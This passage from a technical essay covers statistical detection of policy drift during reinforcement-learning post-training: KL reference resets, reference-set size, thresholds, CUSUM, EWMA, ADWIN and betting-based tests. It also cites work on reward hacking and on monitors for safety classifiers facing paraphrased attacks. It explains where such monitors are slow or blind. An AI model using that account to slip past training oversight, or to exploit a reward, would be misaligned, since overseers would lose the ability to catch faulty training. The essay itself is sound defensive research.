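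*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also counts DeepSeek's training methods from 2024 and 2025 among those with resets. It classes the Kimi models' methods as resetting the reference implicitly, because their loss ties each update to a recent policy. The paper's theoretical case for resets concerns coverage, measured by the average number of responses a model must generate to produce one of the best ones. In a problem constructed for the paper, the starting model needs at most six responses on average. Ordinary policy-gradient training then makes the best response exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent this. With resets, the penalty can be strong enough to preserve coverage within each stage while the policy still reaches the optimum over many stages. The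 problem is a worst case with a single prompt, so it does not show how often real runs lose coverage this way.

Resetting the reference makes the logged divergence a poor record of total movement. Suppose a run has five stages and the divergence reaches 2 nats at the end of each. The log shows only five separate rises to 2 nats. To see how far the policy could have moved, we can model each stage as a shift in the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A shift of m gives a divergence of m²/2 nats, so each stage moves the mean by 2.

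- If all five shifts go in the same direction, the total is 10, and the policy ends 10²/2 = 50 nats from the start.
- If they go in unrelated directions, at right angles to one another, the total distance is √(5 × 2²) = √20, and the policy ends 10 nats from the start.

The five logged values add up to 10 nats, which is correct only if the stages shift the policy in unrelated directions. When the reward model stays the same, the shifts are likely to be closer to a single direction. A stage that reaches the optimum under its KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so five such stages multiply it by exp(5r/β). A single stage with a penalty weight of β/5 would produce the same policy, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also derives this result. If rewards are normally distributed, the divergence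 grows with the square of the number of stages, which again gives 25 × 2 = 50 nats. At 50 nats, a typical response is about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, while the logged value of 2 nats corresponds to a factor of about 7. Real stages often stop before reaching their optimum, and developers may change the prompts or the reward between them, so the true figure will usually differ from both 10 and 50.

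A large hidden distance does not prove that the reward has failed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a large reward model in place of human raters and measured the smaller training reward model's error on the policy's current summaries. The error fell towards the end of each stage, once the reward had levelled off. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model, but made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). In a second experiment, on general instructions, an ordinary KL penalty did better than resets at two of three model sizes.

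The simplest remedy for monitoring is to keep the starting model and also log the policy's divergence from it, whatever reference the penalty uses. This requires running the starting model on some of the sampled responses, but one batch in ten would be enough to follow a slow drift. The second curve would show whether the changes from each stage are adding up or cancelling out.

### How large a fixed reference must be

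A fixed reference contributes the same sampling error to every comparison, so this error never averages out as the noise in later batches does. If the reference contains 256 responses, the error in its mean is about one standard deviation of a batch mean, which is as large as 100 steps of drift in the running example. With 1,000 responses, the error is about half that, or 50 steps of drift. A test that treats the comparisons as independent can eventually raise a false alarm because of this error alone. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, a naive fixed-reference test exceeded its nominal 5% false alarm rate, and small reference sets made this worse.

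Shaer and colleagues correct for the error with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For a reference of n independent scores, the inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the share of reference scores below any value differs from the true share by at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, subtract an allowance for ε from every update of the martingale, whatever the outcome, so the evidence tends to grow only when the average rank of the new scores differs from 0.5 by more than ε. They calculate that the overall chance of a false alarm can reach α + (1 − α)δ, where α is the test's own limit. If α and δ are both 5%, the total is 9.75%.

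With 1,000 reference responses and 95% confidence, the band extends about 0.043 on each side. In the running example, the average rank of a new score is Φ(μ/√2), where μ is the shift in standard deviations of a single score. This average does not exceed 0.543 until about step 244. Before then, the evidence does not tend to grow, however many responses the detector processes, and the alarm would come later than that step. Narrowing the band to 0.01 on each side takes about 18,400 reference responses, and the evidence then tends to grow from about step 57.

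| Reference responses | Band on each side | Step at which the drift exceeds the band | Power ceiling for the shift at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.085 | Not within 400 steps | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 244 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 0.021 | 122 | 99% |
| 18,400 | 0.010 | 57 | Over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a result of Kuang and Xia that is explained below.

The band is wider than this test needs because it covers the error at every point of the distribution, while the evidence depends only on the average rank. With 1,000 reference responses, the chance error in the average rank has a standard deviation of 1/√12,000, or about 0.009. A 95% band on the average alone would extend only 0.018 on each side, and the running example would exceed it at about step 102. Much of the wait until step 244 comes from the choice of band, so a better correction could shorten it without extra responses.

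Kuang and Xia do without a band. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 intervals, and they prove that, while nothing has changed, the next score falls into interval j with probability

(1 + number of earlier new scores in interval j)/(n + t),

where t counts the new scores, including the next one. If an interval is wider than it should be by chance, more new scores land in it, and the formula raises its probability accordingly. The martingale gains only when the scores depart from this prediction, so the reference's sampling error does not inflate false alarms.

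The methods differ widely in speed when the reference is small. Kuang and Xia tested them on photographs with strong artificial corruptions, using between 20 and 50 clean images as the reference. With 20 clean images, their method reached 80% detection after 28 observations and a growing pool after 176, while the method of Shaer and colleagues had not reached it after 5,000. With 50, their method took 20 observations, the growing pool 40, and Shaer and colleagues' method 94. In Shaer and colleagues' own tests on corrupted photographs, their method beat the growing pool once the reference contained at least 500 images.

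In a long training run, though, Kuang and Xia's correction brings back some of the contamination, because its prediction uses the earlier new scores as well as the reference. The signal from a constant shift is multiplied by (n + 1)/(n + t), so with 1,000 reference responses it has halved after about four batches. By step 300 of the running example, the prediction uses 76,800 new scores and only 1,000 reference scores, so the method is in effect comparing each response with the average of the run. A steady drift would then give roughly half the signal it would give against an exact fixed reference, much as it does with a growing pool.

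Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Kuang and Xia prove a limit for every detector that keeps its false-alarm probability at or below α for all possible score distributions. If the reference scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the new scores have a mean that is higher or lower by μ, the chance of ever detecting the change is at most

Φ(√n · |μ| − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)).

With α = 5%, 1,000 reference responses and the running example's shift at step 100, the ceiling is 63%, even with unlimited responses from the shifted policy. Those responses would determine the current distribution exactly but add no information about the original one.

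The ceiling applies to a shift that is complete by the time monitoring begins and stays constant afterward. If the policy is still changing, its outputs also differ from its earlier ones, and the detector can use that difference without relying on the reference set. The ceiling matters most when developers want to know whether the outputs of a policy that has stopped changing differ from a small set of checked responses.

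The size of the reference set is therefore a reason to prefer the starting model's responses for measuring movement. Generating 18,400 of them takes about as much sampling as 72 training steps, or 18% of the running example's total, and developers can reuse them in later runs with the same starting model and prompts. Having people check that many responses would cost far more.

### A rule for renewing the reference

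Even a large fixed reference becomes less useful as training succeeds. Once the policy is far from its starting point, the alarm stays on permanently and cannot show whether anything has gone wrong since. Developers then need a newer reference, but if they simply adopt the latest outputs, they may make a faulty policy the new standard. A cautious rule would work as follows:

1. Keep the original reference set and record the distance from it throughout the run.
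2. When the policy has moved far enough to raise an alarm, save the checkpoint and have people check a random sample of its responses against the rewards.
3. If the rewards hold up, add responses from that checkpoint as a second reference set, separate from the original. If they don't, add nothing.
4. From then on, raise an alarm when a batch is too far from every approved set.

Suppose developers do this at step 300 of the running example and the rewards hold up. At step 400, the batch mean is 1 standard deviation from the new set and 4 from the original. The smaller number measures movement since the last check, and the larger one measures the policy's total movement.

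Developers can keep the reference from drifting along with the policy by replacing it only after a check passes. If they replaced it every 50 steps without a check, the gap in the running example would never exceed 0.5. ProRL resets its KL reference when the reward stops improving, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does so after a fixed number of steps. Those may be good times to reset a penalty, but neither a stalled reward nor a step count is evidence that the reward is still accurate.

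The approved sets should stay separate because merging them can make unchecked responses look typical. A merged set with equal numbers of responses from steps 0 and 300 would have a mean score of 1.5 batch standard deviations, the same as a batch from step 150, which nobody checked. If the sets are kept separate, that batch's mean is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of each set.

The main constraint is human judgement, because people can check only small samples. A set of 300 responses has a confidence band of 0.078 on each side, which is too wide to detect slow movement. Developers can generate thousands more responses from the saved checkpoint on the same prompts and use them all as the reference. The human check then applies to the whole checkpoint, subject to sampling error. Even if reviewers find all 300 rewards correct, about 1% of the checkpoint's rewards could still be wrong,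 which is enough for a rare exploit to enter the new reference set and later spread.

Each extra set also widens the range of outputs that the detector accepts, so a badly chosen set can hide a later problem. Developers must store the checkpoints, compute the score against every set, and allow for the extra comparisons when they choose a threshold. If they retrain the reward model, they have to repeat the checks, because approval under the old reward model is no evidence about the new one.

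## Setting a threshold that is checked at every step

Once the detector has a score and a reference set, developers have to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. A threshold high enough to prevent most false alarms over a whole run also delays the alarm when the policy does drift.

### A threshold for one look

The simplest threshold is a quantile of the reference scores. To flag about 1% of ordinary responses, developers can score 1,000 reference responses and put the threshold near the tenth highest. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a version with an exact guarantee, which turns each new score into a p-value:

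p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of reference scores. If the new score and the reference scores are exchangeable, a rule that flags p-values of 0.01 or less will flag an ordinary response with a probability of at most 1%, whatever the scores' distribution. That probability is an average over possible reference sets, so the rate for one small set can be higher.

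The smallest p-value this formula can give is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.001 with 1,000 reference scores. A detector that tracks batch means needs a whole batch for each reference value. The running example will need p-values as small as 0.000025, which would take 39,999 reference batches, or about 10.2 million responses. That is 100 times as many as the run produces.

Developers can avoid this burden by assuming a distribution for the scores and calculating the p-value from its formula. This p-value is only nominal, because it is wrong if the assumption is wrong. Suppose developers assume a normal distribution, but the scores follow an exponential one, which has a longer upper tail. A threshold 3 standard deviations above the mean then flags 1.8% of ordinary responses instead of the expected 0.135%. The mean of a batch of 256 scores is much closer to normally distributed, but the fit is worst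 far out in the tail, where strict thresholds lie. The batch mean would still be more than 4.06 of its own standard deviations above its expected value about three times as often as the normal formula predicts.

The p-values behind MOP, the outlier share that Miao and colleagues track, are nominal in this sense, and small errors add up over many coordinates. If the true standard deviation on each of 128 coordinates is 5% larger than the estimate, about 7% of an unchanged policy's responses have a p-value below 0.01, instead of 1%.

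### Four hundred looks

Now suppose that the distribution is exactly right and that developers raise an alarm whenever a batch mean is more than 3 standard deviations above its starting value. An unchanged policy exceeds this threshold in 0.135% of batches. Over 400 independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^400 = 42%.

To limit the chance of any false alarm during the whole run to 1%, developers can divide that 1% equally among the steps. This allows a 0.0025% chance at each step and puts the threshold at about 4.06 standard deviations. The 1% limit holds even if the readings are correlated, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step.

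The mean in the running example rises to only 4 standard deviations by step 400, so it never reaches this threshold, but noise pushes some individual batches above it. The last column of the table gives the step by which half of all runs with this drift would have raised an alarm.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of a false alarm in 400 unchanged steps | Average steps to a false alarm | Half of drifting runs raise an alarm by step |
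|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 42% | 741 | 94 |
| 3.66 | 5% | 8,000 | 159 |
| 4.06 | 1% | 40,000 | 198 |

Cutting the false-alarm chance from 42% to 1% roughly doubles the wait for an alarm. This is a fairly good trade-off, but at step 198 the detector bases its alarm on only the last 256 of the roughly 50,000 responses it has processed.

Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, measured a similar effect in a search through past data. Song simulated sequences of 120 observations and first set thresholds for comparing the observations before and after one fixed point, which gave false-alarm rates of 4% to 6%. When Song applied the same thresholds to the largest difference over all candidate points, the rates rose to between 30% and 51%. Setting the thresholds from the largest difference in each simulated sequence brought the rates back to between 4% and 6%. The same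 remedy works for a training run because a run raises an alarm exactly when its highest reading passes the threshold.

### Average run length or a bounded chance

The third column of the table gives the average run length (ARL), the mean number of steps to a false alarm when nothing has changed. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden used the ARL in 1971 to build the first minimax theory of change detection, which required a minimum ARL and measured detection delay in the worst case.

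False alarms can be common even when the ARL is longer than the run. At a threshold of 3 standard deviations, the ARL is 741 steps, yet 42% of 400-step runs with no drift have a false alarm. For common detectors, the time until a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* explains, so the chance of a false alarm within n steps is about 1 − exp(−n/ARL). Keeping that chance to 1% over 400 steps requires an ARL of about 40,000 steps.

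The conversion fails for detectors with unusual waiting times. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, points out that a minimum ARL constrains only the mean time to a false alarm, so false alarms can still be concentrated at the start. A detector that raised an alarm at step 1 in half of all runs, and at step 80,000 in the rest, would have an ARL of about 40,000 but be useless for a 400-step run. Ramdas therefore also requires that, for a required ARL of A, the chance of a false alarm by step n be at most n/A for every n. If A is 40,000, the chance of a false alarm within 400 steps can be at most 1%.

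A stricter guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. No constant threshold on independent readings can provide this, because an unchanged policy will eventually exceed it. Developers can instead raise the threshold over time. For example, if they allow a false-alarm chance of 0.01/(t(t + 1)) at step t, the chances add up to 1% over an endless run. The threshold is then 2.58 standard deviations at step 1, 5.29 at step 400 and 6.77 at step 40,000. Any such scheme makes late changes harder to detect, and Song lists how much harder as an open question.

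Test martingales provide the same guarantee in another way. A test martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if nothing changes. *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems* proves the corresponding bound for a ratio that compares the probability of the data with and without a change at an unknown time. But many detectors start a new martingale at every step and add them up, so that a late change doesn't have to make up for a martingale's earlier decline. Song warns that the guarantee does not hold for this sum. A threshold of 100 then guarantees only an ARL of at least 100 steps. If the ARL were exactly 100 and the time to a false alarm were exponentially distributed, 98% of unchanged 400-step runs would have a false alarm.

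For a single expensive training run, the most useful thing to limit is the chance of a false alarm over the planned length. One false alarm can stop the run while people check responses, and an average over thousands of hypothetical steps is a poor guide to whether that will happen. A bound that holds forever is stricter than necessary if the run has a fixed end. Developers who might extend the run can set the threshold for the longest length they would consider. Allowing for 800 steps instead of 400 raises it only from 4.06 to 4.21.

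ARL is better suited to continuous operation, such as monitoring a deployed model for years. Some false alarms are then unavoidable, and the ARL shows how often staff will have to investigate one. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) likewise uses the chance of a false alarm for finite sequences and ARL for unbounded ones. For cases where a cluster of false alarms would be a problem, *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a stronger criterion that limits the chance of a false alarm in any block of m consecutive observations. An organisation that monitors many systems may care more about the share of its alarms that are false, and Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend procedures that control this share.

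### Thresholds that adapt

All these calculations assume the policy isn't changing, but even a successful run drifts and will eventually pass a fixed threshold. One possible solution is to move the threshold with the scores.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a rule of this kind for forecasting. Their aim was to produce ranges that contain the true outcome a chosen share of the time, say 90%, even when the data keep changing. After each observation they update

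α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where α is the target error rate, α(t) is the level in use at time t, γ is a step size, and err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise.

For a drift detector, err(t) can be 1 when the detector flags response t, which happens when the response's p-value is at most α(t), and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, each flag lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which raises the threshold for flagging, and each unflagged response raises α(t) by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when the detector flags one response in ten. With a larger step size, the threshold adapts to changes faster but is less stable.

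Gibbs and Candès prove that after T updates the share of errors differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(Tγ).

The proof requires no assumptions about the data. The rule keeps α(t) between −γ and 1 + γ, which bounds the sum of its corrections, and a persistent excess of errors would push the sum past that bound. If the detector in the running example updates after every response, T is 102,400 by the end and the limit is 0.18 percentage points. Whatever the policy does, the overall flagged share must therefore end between 9.8% and 10.2%.

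Because the adaptive rule holds the flagged share near 10%, the share cannot be used to measure drift. In the running example, the share would rise from 10% to 15% with a fixed threshold of 1.28. The adaptive rule prevents this rise by raising the threshold to about 1.53, the original value plus the drift of 0.25. The drift still shows in the threshold over time and in α(t), which falls from 10% to about 6.3%. Single values of α(t) fluctuate by more than a percentage point, so developers should average it over several steps before plotting it.

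This record can disappear if the detector also updates its reference scores. In a test on stock-market volatility, Gibbs and Candès ranked each new error among those of the previous 1,250 trading days. A sliding reference like this leaves α(t) less to correct. This suits forecasting, where the goal is to keep the ranges accurate, and their method did so for all 12 stocks they examined. For monitoring drift, it would be better to keep the reference fixed and watch α(t). But an alarm based on α(t) needs its own threshold, which developers would also check at every step.

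### Calibrating on harmless training runs

Developers can instead include wanted drift in the baseline. They collect complete training runs in which the reward stayed accurate, record the highest reading in each, and set the threshold from those maxima. If the threshold is the largest of n maxima, a new harmless run that is exchangeable with the n earlier ones has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. A false-alarm rate of 5% per run therefore requires 19 harmless runs, and a rate of 1% requires 99.

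The calculation treats each run as a single observation because readings within a run are related. Song shows that ignoring such relationships can cause frequent false alarms. In sequences with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, a test calibrated by shuffling individual observations raised a false alarm in 49% of unchanged sequences. Shuffling blocks of 20 observations lowered the rate to 4.5%, but the test then detected a real change only 22% of the time. With blocks of five, it detected a change 70% of the time and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. Keeping whole runs together avoids having to choose a block length, but it leaves far fewer units for calibration.

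A single constant threshold wastes much of this information. Suppose harmless runs drift as fast as the running example. A 5% false-alarm rate then requires a threshold of about 6.9 standard deviations, because ordinary readings near step 400 are already around 4. A run that jumped to 4 at step 50 would stay below it. If developers subtract the harmless average at each step, the same jump stands 3.5 above the baseline, and the threshold falls to 3.66. (This assumes that harmless runs differ only by sampling noise. In practice their rates of drift will vary, and the threshold has to be higher.)

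*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) describes a different way to tolerate benign drift, which is to count a distribution as changed only if its mean exceeds a limit. With a limit of 2 standard deviations, the first 200 steps of the running example would count as no change. Developers could take the limit from the farthest checkpoint where people have confirmed the rewards, which would tie it to the validated region more directly than a collection of past runs does.

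A threshold calibrated on past runs is reliable only if the new run uses a similar recipe. Suppose a new recipe has a higher learning rate and its harmless runs drift twice as fast as the baseline. Their excess over the baseline then grows by 0.01 standard deviations per step, the same rate as the running example's reading against an unchanged policy. At a threshold of 3.66, half of these harmless runs would raise a false alarm by step 159, and nearly all would by the end. If the new recipe drifts more slowly than the baseline, the check can miss a harmful change that fits within the allowance for ordinary drift. Comparing runs at the same KL divergence instead of the same step might reduce the mismatch, but it would not help if the recipes move the outputs in different directions.

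### Fifty streams without a shift

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested calibration from maxima on four classifiers that estimate whether a prompt is unsafe. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, mostly harmful, such as paraphrased attacks. The main detector used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. To set the threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest value of the statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima.

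All 800 shifted streams eventually raised an alarm. Leong counted 694 as valid detections and rejected the other 106 because the alarm came before the shift or a matching stream without a shift also raised one. The failures were therefore all false alarms rather than missed shifts.

On 200 no-shift streams per classifier, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Noise in the thresholds could easily explain this spread, though Leong did not test this. The 97th percentile of 50 values is close to the second highest. If the 50 maxima are independent, a threshold set at the second highest has a true false-alarm rate of 3.9% on average, with a 95% chance that the rate is between 0.5% and 10.6%. Even 50 harmless training runs, which would be a large collection, would leave the same uncertainty. The calibration and test streams also shared prompts, so the measured rates are not an independent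 check.

Leong also tried a scan martingale, which uses one setting for all four classifiers. The detector starts a new martingale with every score and keeps the latest 50. It converts each score into a two-sided p-value against 500 reference scores and multiplies the evidence in each martingale by 0.3 × p^(−0.7), so the evidence grows when p is below about 0.18. It raises an alarm when any martingale reaches 50/α, or 1,000 for an α of 5%. On the no-shift streams, its false-alarm rates were between 0% and 1.0%.

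The formal guarantee is much weaker than those rates suggest. Dividing α among 50 martingales covers at most 50 steps, because each martingale started after that adds another chance of a false alarm. Even for 50 steps, the bound requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, and Leong does not prove this for a reference set that the detector reuses. The no-shift streams were also drawn at random from the same 500 reference scores, so the test did not measure how often new harmless prompts would raise an alarm. Leong therefore presents the low rates as measurements on these streams, not as an anytime guarantee.

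The scan martingale also missed more shifts in some tests. When shifted prompts entered gradually over 50 steps until they made up 20% of the stream, it detected 13% of the shifts for the classifier Llama Guard, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector found 97%. For another classifier, DeBERTa, which detector found more shifts depended on the data. Leong claims that the scan martingale does not need a separate threshold for each classifier, but not that it detects shifts better.

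The result most relevant to harmless training runs comes from a change in ordinary traffic. Leong assembled harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, and ran the DeBERTa detector on the mixture. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and setting a new threshold on a representative sample brought it down to 2.6%. New sources of prompts are not the same as a new training recipe, but the detector failed for the same reason, which is that its baseline did not include a harmless kind of variation. Recalibrating was easy because harmless prompts take little effort to collect. For a new training recipe, the equivalent sample is a set of completed runs, which developers won't have when they first use the recipe.

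## Whether slow accumulation can be noticed

At the 1% threshold, a detector that looks only at the latest batch takes until step 198 to raise an alarm in half of the drifting runs. A detector that combines evidence across batches can react much sooner, because a steady drift shifts every batch in the same direction while the noise partly cancels.

In the running example, the batch mean at step t has an expected value of 0.01t, measured in its own standard deviations. At step 100 the expected value is one standard deviation above zero, which is easy to mistake for noise. The sum of the first 100 batch means has an expected value of 50.5 and a standard deviation of 10, so on average it is about five standard deviations above zero.

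A plain sum works less well when the drift starts late. If the same rise began at step 300, the sum at step 400 would still have an expected value of 50.5, but the noise from the 300 steps before the drift would double its standard deviation to 20. Most practical methods therefore discard or discount old readings.

### Two running totals

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. Write z for the latest reading, here the batch mean in standard deviations. The detector starts with S(0) = 0 and updates

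S(t) = max{0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k}.

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running total S(t) reaches a level h. Each reading must exceed the allowance k to count as evidence. Subtracting k pulls the total down while nothing has changed, and the floor at zero stops a long quiet period from building up a deficit that later readings would have to make up.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the total as a running log-likelihood ratio, measured from its lowest point so far. If normal readings with standard deviation 1 jump from a mean of 0 to a mean of μ, a reading z adds

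μz − μ²/2 = μ(z − μ/2)

to the log-likelihood ratio. Dividing by μ gives the recursion above with k = μ/2, so the usual choice of allowance is half the shift that developers want to catch.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) forgets gradually instead:

E(t) = (1 − λ)E(t−1) + λz(t).

When the weight λ is small, older readings affect E for longer. For independent readings, the standard deviation of E settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)). The table shows both methods applied to six made-up readings, with k = 0.5 and λ = 0.2.

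| Step | Reading | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.58 |

With an alarm level of 1.5, the CUSUM would raise an alarm at step 6, although no reading exceeded 1.4. That level is far too low for real use. The EWMA's long-run standard deviation is 1/3, so its final value is about 1.7 standard deviations, while the last reading alone is 0.8 standard deviations.

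Smaller weights work better for detecting smaller shifts. In *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021), a chart with a weight of 0.152 detected a shift of half a standard deviation faster than charts with weights of 0.206 or 0.25. Combining methods in more elaborate ways doesn't seem to help much. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared plain CUSUM with a version that smooths the readings first, and found that the smoothed version was slightly faster at detecting very small shifts but substantially slower for medium and large ones.

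Xie, Zou and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a sequence whose mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500, which is invisible in a plot of the data. CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. This was much faster than average, since the expected delay is nearly 250 observations by a standard approximation that assumes its running total starts from zero. Halving the alarm level would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

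### The ideal case

The fastest detection to hope for in the running example comes from a detector that knows the starting distribution, the slope and the starting time exactly. At step s it compares a normal distribution with mean 0.01s against one with mean 0. If the drift is real, the log-likelihood ratio gains (0.01s)²/2 on average. Adding these gains over t steps gives an expected log evidence of about

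0.01² × t³/6.

The expected log likelihood ratio reaches ln 100, or about 4.6, near step 65. The likelihood ratio is a test martingale, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if nothing changes. Its logarithm varies considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of about 3 at step 65.

By step 65, the average response has moved by only 0.04 of the standard deviation across individual responses. The AUROC for telling responses at that step from the starting model's is about 0.51, barely better than chance.

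Because evidence grows with the cube of the number of steps, most of it arrives late. By step 33, the detector has accumulated about an eighth of the evidence required for detection, and half of the total arrives in about the last 13 steps. Cubic growth also helps with detecting slow drifts. The time to reach a given level of evidence is proportional to the slope raised to the power −2/3, so a drift ten times slower takes only 4.6 times as long to detect, compared with ten times as long for a detector that triggers when the expected batch mean passes a fixed threshold.

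### Slow and fast slopes

Most of the theory concerns a single abrupt change. If the distributions before and after the change are known, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay among detectors with the same average time to a false alarm. That delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm, divided by the KL divergence between the two distributions. Under steady drift, the distribution keeps changing after the drift begins, and its divergence from the original grows at every step.

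The average path is still easy to work out. If the readings rise by a per step, the CUSUM starts to climb steadily once they exceed the allowance, at step k/a, and the expected rise reaches h at about step

k/a + √(2h/a).

The table applies this to three slopes. Each CUSUM level gives an average run length of about 40,000 steps, by the same standard approximation. Because of noise, alarms typically come somewhat earlier than the table shows, especially when only the latest batch is used, since one unusually high reading is then enough to trigger an alarm.

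| Detector | Slope 0.001 | Slope 0.01 | Slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch, threshold 4.06 | 4,060 | 406 | 41 |
| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 4.5 | 1,095 | 130 | 20 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 8.7 | 632 | 92 | 18 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 15.9 | 428 | 81 | 20 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.1, h = 32.3 | 354 | 90 | 26 |
| Ideal detector, 1% limit | 302 | 65 | 14 |

At the running example's slope of 0.01, an allowance of 0.25 comes within about 16 steps of the ideal, and being wrong by a factor of two adds only about ten more. The allowance matters more for very slow drift. At a slope of 0.001, only the smallest allowance in the table is likely to produce an alarm within 400 steps.

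An EWMA does about as well. Its expected value crosses a threshold of 4.06 of its own standard deviations at step 102 for λ = 0.1 and at step 80 for λ = 0.02. Reducing λ further eventually delays the crossing because the average lags too far behind. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control that is New, Nonparametric, Simple* (2019) describes both methods as tools for detecting small persistent changes rather than large changes in individual batches. Developers who also worry about software faults can check the latest batch separately.

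Developers can also estimate the size of the shift as they go. In *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022) replace the known mean after the change with an estimate from the last w readings. Under drift, this estimate always lags behind the current mean. In the running example, a window of 50 batches gives a lag of about 0.26 standard deviations and a sampling error of 0.14. A threshold of ln 40,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 40,000 steps, and the expected log evidence would reach it at about step 95. The method requires no guess about the slope, but it still assumes that the starting distribution is known.

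### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, an algorithm that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, uses the data to set the length of its window of recent readings. It tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the oldest readings. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

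For a steady rise of a per step, the averages of the two parts differ by a·w/2 in a window of w readings, wherever the split falls. Equal halves have the least noise, with a standard deviation of 2/√w for the difference. If a cut requires a difference of c standard deviations, the window has to reach

w = (4c/a)^(2/3).

For c = 4 and the running example's slope, the window would have to reach 137 batches, so ADWIN would make its first cut around step 137. A well-chosen CUSUM would detect the drift sooner, because ADWIN has to estimate the old average from the same stream, but ADWIN would not need a reference set. With a slope of 0.001, the window would have to reach 635 batches, so on average ADWIN would make no cut within the run.

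After ADWIN cuts older readings from its window, the remaining readings become the new baseline. This is sensible for a forecasting system that has to keep up with its data, but in training it hides the total movement, as any sliding reference does. Developers who use ADWIN should at least save the average from before each cut, so that they can see when repeated shifts in the same direction form a continuing drift.

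### Why real detectors are slower

All the detectors in the table above, including the ideal one, used the exact starting mean. A mean estimated from a real reference set has some error, which adds up over steps just as drift does. If the estimate is too low by e batch standard deviations, every reading is too high by e. After t steps, the sum of the readings is off by e·t, while its noise has grown only to √t.

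Suppose that developers use 1,000 reference responses. The standard deviation of their mean is about 0.5 in batch units. If the mean happens to be too low by this amount and the policy never changes, the ideal detector's expected log evidence is

0.01 × 0.5 × t²/2 − 0.01² × t³/6,

which passes ln 100 at about step 53. An unchanged policy would thus typically cause an alarm earlier than the real drift would have with a perfect reference. An error at least this large in this direction occurs in about one reference set in six.

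The CUSUM's allowance offsets only part of an error in the reference mean. With k = 0.25 and h = 15.9, a reference mean that is too low by 0.125 reduces the average run length before a false alarm from 40,000 steps to about 2,100. Keeping the error below 0.125 about 95% of the time takes roughly 63,000 reference responses.

Correlation between responses also slows detection. Suppose a batch has eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and the scores of any two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The batch then carries as much information about the mean as 83 independent responses would, and the ideal detector takes until step 95 instead of 65. Developers can estimate the true noise from repeated batches of the starting model. If they assume independence, the detector's results will seem more certain than they are.

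### Testing by betting

The methods so far require a known distribution for the readings. Testing by betting requires only a bet that would be fair if nothing had changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, stakes part of it on the next observation and never borrows. If the wealth grows a lot, the bettor has been predicting something that the no-change hypothesis rules out.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a simple bet of this kind on p-values. In an equivalent form, let p be the rank of a new score as a share of the reference set, so that p is 0.8 if the score exceeds 80% of the reference scores. The wealth is multiplied by

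1 + η(p − 0.5),

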